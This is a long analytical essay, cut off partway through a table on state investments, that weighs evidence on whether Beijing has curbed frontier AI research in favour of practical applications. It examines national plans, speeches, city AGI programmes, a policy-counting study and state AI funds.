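# Has China curbed frontier AI research in favour of practical applications?

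## The claim, the people who make it and what would count as a curb

China and the United States are home to most of the companies that build the world's most capable AI models. Frontier AI research means building general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached anywhere, including running the very large computations that train them. Practical application, which officials and economists also call deployment or diffusion, means using existing AI in factories, hospitals, government offices and consumer products. Since 2025 many commentators have said that the Chinese government steers the country's AI industry towards practical application and away from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do.

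In its weak form, the claim is that Beijing prefers applications, which its leaders talk about more and set more targets for. In its strong form, it is that Beijing holds frontier research back, either by limiting it or by moving money, chips and people out of it. Commentators easily move from one to the other, but a government that wants AI in every hospital may leave the laboratories alone or give them more money, since better models make better hospital tools. Inferring a curb from a preference requires assuming that whatever went to the hospitals would otherwise have gone to the laboratories. That is sometimes true, since a chip answering patients' questions cannot train a new model at the same time. But often a factory owner who buys inspection cameras, for example, would not otherwise have spent the money on a training run.

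### How the argument has run since 2024

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, made an early case for the strong form of the claim. In remarks in Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*, he asked why a government that likes its power would give up control by letting a Chinese company build AGI. The broadcaster CNBC reported his view in December 2024, and Newsio's *China’s AI balancing act* (2024) reproduces that report. He was predicting from motive what a ruling party would do once it saw the danger, and he expected Washington to do much the same.

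The weak form of the claim reached a wide audience in August 2025. On 19 August, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu wrote in the New York Times that China was "far less concerned" with building AI that surpasses humans than with using the technology at hand (New Savanna's *NYTimes on AI* (2025) reprints long passages). Their examples were all practical uses of AI, in the WeChat app, hospitals and electric cars, and in village contests where farmers improved AI tools for the harvest. Chin and Huang then reported in *China has a different vision for AI. It might be smarter* (2025) that Xi Jinping had recently said little about AGI and wanted a tech industry "strongly oriented toward applications". They presented the American and Chinese strategies as opposing bets, with China likely to lag if its bet proved wrong.

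The Wall Street Journal published that article on 30 August, and much of the later repetition comes from it. The Indian newspaper Mint reprinted it on 1 September, OODA Loop carried its opening, and Newsmax (2025) summarised it, so all four versions come from the same reporting. The Newsmax summary keeps the important qualification that Alibaba and DeepSeek continued to signal interest in AGI, which suggested that Beijing might be keeping its options open.

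Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued the weak form at more length in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China on 14 September 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think present methods are promising but probably not sufficient. They added that the leadership had not made AGI a national target, and they saw no sign of major investment in a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. But the essay also describes government plans to supply firms of all sizes with more data and more compute (the computing power, mainly advanced chips, needed to train and run AI). Those plans are hard to reconcile with the idea that the government is holding its laboratories back, even if it may not be racing to AGI.

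Two analysts made a similar claim in Foreign Policy, according to Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025). On 28 January 2026, The Guardian's *China Lags Behind the U.S. in AI Frontier* (2026) described Beijing's policy as focused on real-life applications, but noted that Chinese companies had begun to voice grand visions of their own. The headline of a book excerpt by Ngai and Leung (2026), *China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, described the country as playing "a completely different game".

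The replies mostly dispute what people infer from the weak form of the claim, rather than the weak form itself. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, answered Schmidt and a like-minded op-ed by Jack Shanahan, a retired American general. It agreed that China outpaces the United States in spreading AI through society, and that the American focus on large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, distracts companies from alternatives. But it denied that China had played down its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. It pointed out that several leading Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from embodied AI, meaning systems in robots and other machines that learn by acting in the physical world. One of them is Zhang Yaqin, a former head of the search company Baidu. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race*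 also quotes him in support of the applications side, saying that American firms focus on the model while Chinese ones emphasise applying it. The two views are consistent if he expects AGI to develop on factory floors.

In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* went further than CSET and treated frontier research and diffusion as mutually supporting parts of one policy. In 2026, after the release of two strong Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, an essay in The Wire China called it a "misconception" to read the deployment drive as proof that China is "not AGI-pilled", that is, not convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything.

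In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) reasoned that a government sprinting towards AGI would import as many advanced American chips as it could, put the country's compute under central control and stop its companies from giving their best models away. In February 2026 he saw Beijing doing none of this. These tests are good at distinguishing a sprint from anything slower, but they cannot distinguish a curb from ordinary support, and the strong form of the claim depends on that difference.

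### How a frontier model is made, and where a government can step in

A model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a frontier model has many billions of them. In pre-training, the network predicts the next fragment of text over an enormous body of writing, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the next predictions slightly better. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. In post-training, the developer makes the model useful by training it on examples of good answers from people or other models, and on tasks that a program can score, such as programming exercises. For these tasks, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer may then sell access to the model, or release it as an open-weight model by publishing the parameters for anyone to download, run and modify.

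The balance between these stages has changed quickly. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will use a projected 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%. These figures are partly projections and cover only American companies. If Chinese laboratories are moving the same way, a cap on the size of a single pre-training run would not affect most of their work, but a shortage of chips would hinder every stage.

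A government can act before training by controlling the supply of money, chips, data and researchers. During training, it can license or cap large runs. It can also require approval before a model is released, or restrict where a finished model may go. Controls on a later stage can affect an earlier one. China's generative-AI rules of August 2023 apply to companies that serve the public, but Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line* explains that they also cover training data. A laboratory that intends to release a model therefore has to consider the rules from the start.

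### Who acts for "Beijing"

"China" here refers to several bodies. The Communist Party leadership is at the top. It consists of General Secretary Xi and the Politburo, a committee of some two dozen senior officials, and it sets policy direction partly through study sessions with invited experts. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns that direction into national plans, including AI Plus, the August 2025 programme to spread AI through the economy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and is the main regulator of AI services open to the public.

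The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology works on bringing AI into manufacturing, the Ministry of Science and Technology supports research, and the Ministry of Commerce handles trade. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) relays a Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that the Ministry of Commerce led talks in mid-2026 with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Cities and provinces also have their own policies. The municipal government of Beijing backed an institute for general AI in 2020, well before ChatGPT, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

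The relative influence of these bodies has changed. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, the science ministry led after 2017 and the CAC from 2020. The NDRC then gained influence after ChatGPT and a weak economy made growth more urgent than control. The order of signatures on a regulation is one sign of rank, and on the 2023 generative-AI rules the NDRC came second, behind the CAC and ahead of five others. The Carnegie Endowment lists the leading agency since early 2025 as "TBD".

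That history also supports the strong form of the claim better than motive alone does. The Carnegie Endowment finds that the Party loosens control of technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. On this pattern, the success of DeepSeek, the start-up whose R1 model put China near the frontier in early 2025, should lead to more control. But the weak economy is a reason to loosen control, and the two factors had not previously favoured opposite policies.

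### Four readings of an official act

When officials promote applications or regulate AI, the act can bear on frontier research in four ways.

| Reading | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | An official act meant to limit frontier research | The State Council forbids companies to train any model larger than those already on sale. |
| Diversion | An official decision moves money, chips or people from frontier research to applications | The NDRC takes 10,000 chips that a state computing centre had promised to a laboratory's next model and assigns them to hospital chatbots. |
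| Side effect | An official act with another purpose slows frontier research | The CAC orders a new test of chatbots' political answers, and a laboratory takes forty engineers off its next model for three months to pass it. |
| Emphasis | Officials give applications more attention and take nothing from frontier research | The industry ministry sets a target for AI in car plants, and the laboratories keep the same budgets, chips and staff. |

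Restraint depends on purpose, so an order to stop frontier research counts as restraint even if every laboratory evades it. A side effect depends on consequences, which no document can establish by itself. Showing diversion requires evidence that chips or money were headed for frontier research before an official redirected them. Without that evidence, a new fund for factory robots counts as emphasis, whatever its size.

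People can disagree about where frontier research ends and application begins. Chinese laboratories tend to define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. If a ministry moved a team from a large language model to robotics, an American observer would probably say the team had been diverted from frontier research, but a Chinese scientist who expects AGI to need a body might say it was still doing frontier research.

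### What each kind of evidence can carry

Speeches are the weakest evidence, because they commit nobody to a particular act. Both camps have cited Xi. Chin and Huang describe him as calling for an industry oriented towards applications, while the Jamestown Foundation reads his April 2025 call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" as covering frontier breakthroughs too. Translation is a further difficulty, because the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI as opposed to AI for a single task. Chan argues that a 2023 Politburo text used it in that looser sense.

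A written plan counts for more, since ministries and provinces can base their budgets and targets on it, though some plans carry more weight than others. Before the State Council gave AI Plus a detailed text, the Carnegie Endowment described it as closer to a "policy meme" than a policy, a rallying cry that did not divide the work among ministries.

Binding rules are even stronger evidence, because a company that breaks one faces consequences. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* sorts China's rules into layers of basic laws, administrative measures for particular technologies, and technical standards. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) describes how Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, warned investors in its Hong Kong listing papers about the substantial burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI-related regulations. So the rules do reach a company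 that builds frontier models. The warning doesn't show how much they slow the company, partly because listing papers are meant to disclose every risk it can identify.

Enforcement ranks above rules because rules can also go unenforced. China's 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what users see, pushed platforms to add an option to turn recommendations off. It also required them to "actively transmit positive energy", which the Carnegie Endowment judges too vague to enforce.

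The strongest evidence of a curb would be a measured effect, such as a delayed model, a cancelled training run or researchers moving to other work. According to Mint, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, has noted that testing requirements at first delayed some launches and pushed some companies away from generative AI, but he also holds that the industry stayed competitive. The delays look like a side effect of the requirements, and they don't necessarily mean that research slowed, since a laboratory can keep training its next model while it waits for permission to release the last one.

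If official or company statements don't mention frontier research, that proves little about whether it has been curbed. Qian gives the example of MiniMax in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The start-up's Chinese peers regard it as purely commercial, but in February 2026 it claimed that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. Many in Silicon Valley would call this a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, but MiniMax did not use the term.

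### What would have happened otherwise

Even when a slowdown has been measured, showing that an official act caused it requires a comparison with how research would have gone without the act. Suppose a laboratory used to finish a major model every six months and takes nine after a new rule comes in. The rule accounts for the extra three months only if the laboratory would otherwise have kept to six. It might have slowed anyway because its chips ran short, its investors stopped paying, or the next improvement was harder to find.

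American controls on chip exports make this comparison unusually difficult for China. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the limits in 2023, the year China's generative-AI rules took effect. Differences between Chinese laboratories' work before and after August 2023 could therefore reflect the chip controls, the rules or both. The Carnegie Endowment judges the controls' early impact modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied. Some of the effect probably came later and mixed with the effects of whatever Chinese regulators were doing by then.

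People in the industry tend to blame limited access to chips. In a July 2024 interview quoted by TIME, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Egypt Independent reports that experts cite both limited capital and restricted access to chips. Beijing also affects the supply. Chan describes it as cautious about importing Nvidia's H200 chips, so Washington is not responsible for every shortage.

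A shortage of compute may contribute to the preference for applications. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that limited compute forces Chinese companies to trade off near-term progress on models against longer-term resilience to sanctions. Qian suggests that the same shortage gives Chinese researchers a reason to favour theories of AGI in which compute matters less and robots matter more. If that is right, the shortage could be behind both the push for applications and any slowness at the frontier, without either causing the other.

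Some comparisons would be more reliable than a simple before and after. Two laboratories with similar chips might face different rules because one serves the public and the other serves only businesses. An official order might come so suddenly that chip supply could not have changed in the same weeks. The strongest evidence would be records of a project that a laboratory had planned and funded, then dropped when an official told it to.

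## What national plans and leaders' speeches ask for

AI Plus (State Council, 2025) sets numerical targets for the use of AI but none for frontier research. This supports the weaker claim that China prefers practical applications. But the State Council also told officials to support basic theory, new kinds of model and very large computing clusters, and set no limits on any of them. Commentators mostly argue about the narrower question of whether the national texts make AGI a goal, and part of that argument is about what a few Chinese phrases mean.

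### How a speech becomes a target

Chinese national plans consist largely of instructions to other officials, and they usually take their direction from earlier remarks by the top leader. AI Plus came about this way. In April 2025 Xi spoke about AI at a Politburo study session. In June, according to the Jamestown Foundation, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) met to study his latest instructions and plan how factories would use large models. In August the State Council issued the AI Plus document to every province and central ministry. In the closing part, the State Council puts the NDRC in charge of coordination and tells regions and ministries to carry out the programme in ways that suit local conditions (国务院, 2025, in Chinese).

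Ministries then wrote versions for their own sectors. CSET (2025) calls the energy plan a spinoff of AI Plus. The plan covers uses such as predicting equipment failures and replacing people in dangerous coal-mining jobs, but not how to supply electricity to the AI industry itself. The *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, in CSET's translation, lists AI Plus as one of its two bases. Eight central agencies, including the NDRC and the CAC, signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which includes a goal of three to five general-purpose large models.

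Provinces and large cities do the same, and sometimes promise more than the central government asked for. The State Council wants its main adoption measure above 70% by 2027. Chongqing, a city with the rank of a province, promised to pass 70% by 2026 and 80% by 2027 in an action plan from its government's general office (重庆市人民政府办公厅, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案*, 2025). Local officials know that their superiors will judge them partly on targets, so a number in a central document can change their behaviour more than general encouragement does. This is the most plausible way for AI Plus to divert money from research without anyone ordering it, because officials with a target for adoption and none for research might favour adoption when they spend.

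### The 2017 plan and its one line on AGI

The State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan (国务院, *新一代人工智能发展规划*, 2017) in July 2017, the year after the British company DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. The plan's opening describes AI as a new focus of international competition and proposes to build a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) for China. It also says AI will help the whole economy and society move faster from digital to "intelligent". The State Council thus wanted both technical leadership and wide application eight years before AI Plus.

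For basic research, the plan includes work on "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. Chan, who writes the newsletter High Capacity, notes that this is the plan's only mention of AGI, and a passing one. The Jamestown Foundation quotes the same line but gives it far more weight. It argues that the line made AGI part of the definition of "new-generation AI", the plan's name for the whole field, so a leader who later speaks of new-generation AI is also speaking of AGI. It also cites a phrase in the plan about AI with "strong generalization capabilities".

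Neither phrase supports so strong a reading. The research programme includes one item on AGI, but that does not make its name a synonym for AGI. "Generalisation" is a common machine-learning term for doing well on data that a model did not see in training, and it applies even to spam filters. The line does show that national planners considered research on general AI worth supporting in 2017, when few governments mentioned it.

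### Xi's remarks to the Politburo

Xi first devoted a Politburo study session to AI in October 2018. He called for stronger work on basic theory and urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" (the Jamestown Foundation's translation of 无人区, literally "no-man's-land") of the AI frontier. He did not use the term AGI, which appeared in the official summary of a Politburo meeting in 2023. The People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, then published an article explaining the term.

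Chan bases his looser reading of the term on that article, which contrasts general AI with specialised AI. But the passage he quotes also equates general AI with "strong AI" and describes a system that draws inferences as people do and solves unfamiliar problems creatively. Many American researchers would accept that as a loose description of AGI. His reading is better supported on timing and consequences, because the passage doesn't suggest that such a system is close or that its arrival would upend the balance of power between countries.

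At the April 2025 study session, Xi again called for both applications and research. On applications, he wanted AI research to merge with industrial innovation, companies to lead the effort, and AI to help upgrade traditional industries. On research, he called for advances in "basic theory, methods, and tools" and for hardware and software under Chinese control. He called AI a strategic technology that would lead a new scientific and industrial revolution, but Chan points out that he did not mention AGI.

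The Jamestown Foundation nevertheless calls the session a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, based partly on the supposed meaning of "new-generation AI" and partly on the fact that Xi spoke a few months after DeepSeek released R1. Given the timing, the leaders probably had DeepSeek's success in mind, but that doesn't show what they concluded from it. A leader impressed by R1 might have wanted more models like it without having any view on AGI. Still, the call to catch up in basic theory and core software would be odd in a speech meant to steer researchers away from the frontier.

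### What AI Plus contains

AI Plus covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Most of it concerns applications. The State Council wants AI to help breed crops, run supply chains, tutor pupils, assist doctors, monitor pollution and keep old people company. Chan regards Internet Plus, a 2015 programme to spread internet use through the economy, as the closest parallel to AI Plus.

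Research comes in two places. The section on science concerns AI as a tool for other disciplines, including large models built for scientific work. The later part on basic support deals with AI itself, and several of its items matter to a company training a frontier model:

- Item 7 tells officials to strengthen basic AI theory and to support "multi-path technology exploration and underlying model architecture innovation". It also asks for more efficient ways to train and run models.
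- Item 9 asks for faster progress in the technology of ultra-large computing clusters, the kind of installation that large training runs need, and for better Chinese AI chips.
- Item 12 calls for unconventional ways of developing leading researchers, and encourages them to explore AI's "uncharted territories". The Chinese word is 无人区, the one Xi used in 2018.
- Item 13 promises more public and private finance, including "patient capital", meaning money from investors who will wait years for a return.

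These items set no numerical targets, so they put less pressure on officials than the adoption targets do, but they match what the laboratories want. The phrase "multi-path" also fits one of Chan's explanations for Beijing's lack of urgency about AGI, which is that the government doubts today's large language models will reach AGI even with ever more compute. A government with that doubt would want to fund several approaches and would have no reason to stop any of them.

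A few passages in AI Plus come close to asking for diversion. The part on employment tells officials to guide "innovation resources" towards areas with high potential to create jobs, to soften AI's effect on workers. It would be diversion if a city responded by moving a grant from a model laboratory to a company that trains robot technicians. But AI Plus doesn't specify which areas should receive less, and the instruction appears among measures on job training and hiring. Item 8 asks officials to build datasets with an "application-oriented approach", which might leave a laboratory with more hospital records and fewer of the general texts it wants for pre-training. Item 13 asks for better risk control over state investment in AI, a concern repeated in the October 2026 guidelines against investment bubbles.

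Elsewhere the State Council says that new research results should support new uses, and that demand for new uses should prompt technical breakthroughs. Planners who think this way have no motive to curb research, though their view may prove too hopeful in a country short of chips.

### What the 70% and 90% targets measure

Press accounts often shorten the targets to 70% adoption of AI by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Chinese wording is more specific but also vaguer. It sets the targets for the adoption rate (应用普及率) of "new-generation smart terminals, agents and the like" (新一代智能终端、智能体等). Agents are programs that carry out tasks for their users, such as booking a trip or handling an invoice. Smart terminals are devices, and the State Council's section on consumption lists connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home appliances and wearables as examples. The character 等 ("and the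 like") leaves the list of technologies open, but CSET's English version of the target omits it.

The State Council gives no denominator for either figure. The 70% could be a share of people, households, companies or devices sold. If it is a share of people and owning one AI phone is enough, a city could pass the target because its residents replaced their old phones. Reaching 70% would be much harder if it is a share of companies and each has to use an agent in its daily work. The State Council also gives no starting value, so nobody can say how far the country is from the targets.

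Chongqing's later plan shows what happens when a local government has to turn the phrase into an indicator. The city government published 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) on 31 July 2026, with 13 indicators for the years to 2030. Chinese planners divide indicators into "expected" ones, which guide policy but which governments are not strictly obliged to meet, and "binding" ones, which they are. Five of the 13 are enough to show the pattern:

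| Indicator | 2025 value | 2030 target | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power the city can allocate (petaflops) | 30,000 | 150,000 | Expected |
| Leading AI scientists and engineers | 15 | 50 | Expected |
| Adoption of new-generation AI terminals, agents and the like | None given | 90% | Expected |
| Share of illegal information in training data | None given | At most 5% | Binding |
| Share of generated content that passes checks | None given | At least 90% | Binding |

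Chongqing gives no adoption rate for 2025, although it had promised in December to bring the rate above 70% during 2026. The city also says that it will set up a system to monitor key AI indicators, in line with national arrangements. The 70% figure is the best-known number in China's AI policy, and Chongqing was one of the cities that adopted it most eagerly, but officials there did not yet have the means to check whether the city was meeting that expectation.

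That makes it less likely that the targets divert resources from research. Chongqing also added research figures that AI Plus had lacked, covering computing power, talent and innovation platforms. The only two binding indicators concern the content of training data and of models' answers, and they would affect a laboratory more through the rules on public AI services than through the drive for adoption.

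Compute is the more serious worry, because agents used daily by hundreds of millions of people would need chips that could otherwise be used to train new models. Chinese officials would then have to decide how to divide the chips or leave that to market prices. In AI Plus, the State Council asks for computing supply to be better matched to demand, but it doesn't prioritise either training or everyday use.

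### The 15th Five-Year Plan

Five-year plans cover the whole of government, and other plans have to fit them. The 15th runs from 2026 to 2030, and delegates to the annual parliamentary meetings received the draft in March 2026. In *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI) more than 50 times*, the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce says AI has become a theme of the entire document. The number of mentions indicates how much attention the plan gives AI, but not how much of that attention goes to frontier research rather than practical applications.

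The order of the chapters is more informative. Part Two covers industry, and in *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, it has a chapter titled "Nurture of Emerging Industries and Industries of the Future". Part Three of the Chinese text, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, covers scientific and technological self-reliance and begins with a chapter on original innovation and "core technologies". Part Four, on a digital China, starts with the supply of compute, algorithms and data, followed by a chapter on applying digital and intelligent technology in every field.

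AGI does not appear in any of the chapter headings in these parts. But the planners treat the inputs to AI models as a separate task, ahead of applications, and give basic research its own part of the plan. AI Plus presents the inputs as support for applications, partly because its purpose is to spread the use of AI. Commentators who judge Beijing's priorities from AI Plus alone are therefore likely to overestimate how far those priorities favour applications.

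### The argument from silence

Gong Ke, a former president of Nankai University in Tianjin, has said that AI Plus does not mention AGI, and the Chinese term for it, 通用人工智能, does not appear in the Chinese text. Chan made the same point about the 2017 plan and Xi's April 2025 remarks, and concluded that Beijing does not seem focused on AGI. He wrote in February 2026, before the final 15th Five-Year Plan came out.

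AI Plus does not mention AGI, which suggests that its drafters, who knew the term, did not think of AGI as something the programme had to deliver. The omission is good evidence of this only if they would otherwise have mentioned AGI, and there is some reason to think they would have. Chinese officials use the term freely elsewhere. Chan cites several local governments that use it and a January 2026 report from a state think tank under MIIT that discusses AGI. He also argues that a government trying to hide its interest in AGI would probably stop company founders from talking about it in public, which Beijing has not done.

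The Jamestown Foundation reads the same document in nearly the opposite way, saying that AI Plus wrote "AGI-linked targets" into national planning and made "applied AGI" a benchmark of modernisation. The Chinese text does not support this. Its targets concern phones, cars, wearables and agents, and a car with a voice assistant would count towards them as much as a frontier model would. The Jamestown Foundation also describes the "AI-native enterprises" in AI Plus as having operating logics rooted in general intelligence, but the original describes companies whose architecture and operations are based on 人工智能 (artificial intelligence), without the word "general".

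The national texts of 2017 and 2025 support Gong and Chan's view on AGI more than the Jamestown Foundation's. Jamestown's other main point, that the leadership treats frontier research and diffusion as mutually reinforcing, is better supported. Xi called for both in each of his two speeches, and both are goals of AI Plus. MIIT also called for both at a meeting in June 2025, when it told the industrial system to coordinate general large models with industry-specific ones.

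None of this supports the strong form of the claim. A government can leave AGI out of its plans because it finds the idea vague or distant, or because it expects to catch up once others have shown how to build it. Chan reports that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued at a conference in early 2026 that Chinese teams can quickly replicate a technical path after others have validated it. A government that expects to follow quickly still needs laboratories near the frontier and would want them well supplied with chips and people.

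### Cities that do plan for AGI

The clearest official commitments to AGI come from cities. In 2020, Beijing's municipal government backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which also had the support of the national ministries of science and education. Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, had been a leading researcher in computer vision at the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute works on "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of people.

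In May 2023 the city followed with measures for general AI. According to the Jamestown Foundation, officials were to pool computing power from several cloud providers, build open datasets for pre-training, fund research on large-model algorithms and explore "new paths" to AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems. Shanghai issued its own notice on AGI in April 2025, dividing the subject into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence.

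Chan doubts that this is significant, because in his view the Beijing measures use the term 通用人工智能 ("general AI") as if it meant AI in general and offer the usual support for compute, data and models. Officials elsewhere have used the term for ordinary business competitions, which supports his view. Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" competition in December 2023 with more than 120 companies, and Anhui held one with over 300 teams and subsidies for winners who settled in the province. Both were officially contests in applying AI.

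Chongqing's 2026 plan goes well beyond software that can handle both text and pictures. The city government wants its institute for general AI to develop systems that can generalise across fields, learn and evolve on their own, and make decisions driven by values. It also lists theoretical research on AGI first among its priority technologies, and supports work on linking clusters of 100,000 chips. In the same chapter, it says it wants the institute's results used in hospitals, schools and traffic management, and expects a cluster of local companies to sell them.

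Chongqing's officials wrote this plan under the relevant national plans for 2026 to 2030, a few months after promising to exceed the national adoption target. They saw no conflict between pursuing AGI and promoting adoption, and apparently no instruction from above to leave AGI alone. This is better evidence that China has not curbed AGI research than any reading of Xi's vocabulary, because the officials' careers depend on knowing what Beijing wants. It doesn't show how good the research is, since a city can put AGI at the top of a list without having a laboratory near the frontier.

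Beijing's 2023 measures offered pooled compute, pre-training data and money for large-model research, all of which a frontier laboratory needs. The dispute over whether to translate their subject as AGI or general-purpose AI therefore matters less to the question of a curb than it first appears.

### Counting changes in policy

Chinese governments issue millions of texts, and close reading can cover only a handful. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) tried to measure the direction of policy across a much larger collection. They compare pairs of paragraphs from official documents, one earlier and one later. The first step is to decide whether both govern the same programme or set of rules. If they do, the later paragraph can continue, expand, restrict or reverse the earlier policy.

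Experts labelled 1,000 pairs by hand, and the researchers used these to train Alibaba's open-weight language model Qwen3-14B to do the same. They then ran it on pairs from AI-related documents issued by national, ministerial and provincial bodies between 1980 and 2024. From the period since 2013, under Xi, the model labelled 1,147 pairs as expansions, 86 as restrictions and 18 as reversals. From the period under his predecessor, Hu Jintao, it labelled 36 as expansions and 10 as restrictions. Chang and colleagues conclude that China's AI policy is not the steady tightening that Western media often portray.

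The count of 1,147 expansions against 86 restrictions is weaker evidence against a curb than it looks, because the paper uses both labels in an unexpected way. An expansion is any broadening of a policy's coverage, resources, obligations or strictness, and a restriction is any narrowing, which includes relaxing an obligation. In the paper's own examples, it counts as an expansion when a water ministry adds staffing requirements to its policy on village water stations, and as a restriction when Guangdong stops charging certain steel mills a special electricity price.

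If the CAC had required chatbot companies to register and later also made them pass a security test, this scheme would count the later rule as an expansion of the policy and dropping the test as a restriction. A government that tightened its control of AI every year would therefore produce a long list of expansions, so the count cannot support the paper's conclusion about tightening. It cannot show the reverse either, because a larger research budget also counts as an expansion.

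The figures are also less certain than their precision suggests. The model agreed with the expert labels about as well as two experts agreed with each other (0.524 against 0.527, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the experts themselves found the task hard. When both judged a pair to be a continuation, an expansion or a restriction, they chose the same one of the three in only 7 of 20 cases.

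Of the 65,311 pairs from the Xi period, the model classified 93% as concerning unrelated policies. The collection is also weighted heavily towards provincial documents. Based on the shares Chang and colleagues report, roughly three-quarters of the expansions came from them. National documents changed direction more often, in 9.7% of pairs compared with 1.6% for provincial documents, which mostly repeated or implemented existing policy. This fits the usual picture of provinces turning central decisions into local programmes, though the rate varied widely between provinces and was 15.5% in Anhui and 0.5% in Jilin.

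The count has no separate category for frontier research. An AI-related document may deal with farm drones, hospital records, facial recognition or a training cluster, and an expansion in any of them adds one to the total. Testing the claim would require picking out the directives on model training, computing power and research funding, then separating new support from new obligations. It would also require later documents, because the data end in 2024, before DeepSeek's R1, Xi's second study session on AI, AI Plus and nearly everything else that led commentators to make the claim.

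## Public money for research and official limits on investment

Since late 2024, state funds have bought stakes in several developers of leading models, including Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the start-up behind Kimi K3. If officials had moved public money from frontier laboratories to applications such as hospital chatbots and factory robots, some laboratory would instead have lost a grant or an investor. Over the same period, the central government has repeatedly told officials not to crowd into AI and other new industries, and in October 2026 it threatened to punish those whose blind investments cause heavy losses. These warnings could in principle slow frontier research, but they concern how officials invest and do not limit how capable a model may be.

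### The national funds

The central government has a fund that can invest only in AI, the National AI Industry Investment Fund. According to Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a tally by a self-published investment column, MIIT and the finance ministry set it up in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan. The $8.2 billion AI fund for start-ups that RAND mentions is almost certainly this one, since the two sums match at the early 2025 exchange rate.

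Nearly all of the money came from the third phase of a state semiconductor fund that investors call the Big Fund. The finance ministry, local governments and state banks put $47 billion into that phase in 2024 to develop chipmaking equipment and materials, according to a Financial Times report cited in etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家大基金據報洽談領投DeepSeek首輪融資，估值或達450億美元* (2026). So part of the state money now invested in AI laboratories was first raised for chips.

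Officials have not published a list of the fund's investments. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) reported that Wei Wei, who heads MIIT's science and technology department, announced on 19 October 2026 that the fund had backed a batch of projects. He did not name the companies or the sums. Using business registrations and press reports, the column traced about 16 investments worth roughly 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund. The recipients include DeepSeek, Moonshot, the speech and language company iFlytek, several robot makers and an AI security company. Kling, the video-generation business of the short-video company Kuaishou, received 1.4 billion yuan.

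Such a list probably exaggerates the share that goes to famous laboratories, because journalists notice a stake in DeepSeek and may miss one in a supplier of factory software. The column's author believes that the fund is just slow to invest. If so, most of its money is unspent and could still go to either kind of company.

The CAC and the finance ministry started the older China Internet Investment Fund in 2017. The same author counts at least 36 AI companies among its 100 investments. Of these, 13 work on chips and computing, nine on robots, six on large models, six on applications and data, and two on quantum technology. The CAC therefore helps sponsor a fund with stakes in an industry it regulates. More than half of the 36 companies work on chips, computing or large models, which frontier research needs, although a chip maker may sell mostly to companies that run chatbots.

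China Mobile, the state-owned phone company, has a fund that leans further towards applications. In April 2025 China Mobile presented 21 of the fund's companies as an AI "joint fleet". It classed six as suppliers of computing power, four as model companies and 11 as developers of specific applications.

### State stakes in frontier developers

Local governments were backing frontier developers before the national AI fund existed. These are the main reported investments:

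| Company | Date | State-backed investors | Size of the whole round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | December 2024 | Zhongguancun Science City, in Beijing | 3 billion yuan |
| Zhipu | March 2025 | An industrial fund of Hangzhou City Investment Group | Over 1 billion yuan |
| DeepSeek | June 2026 | National AI Industry Investment Fund | Over 50 billion yuan |
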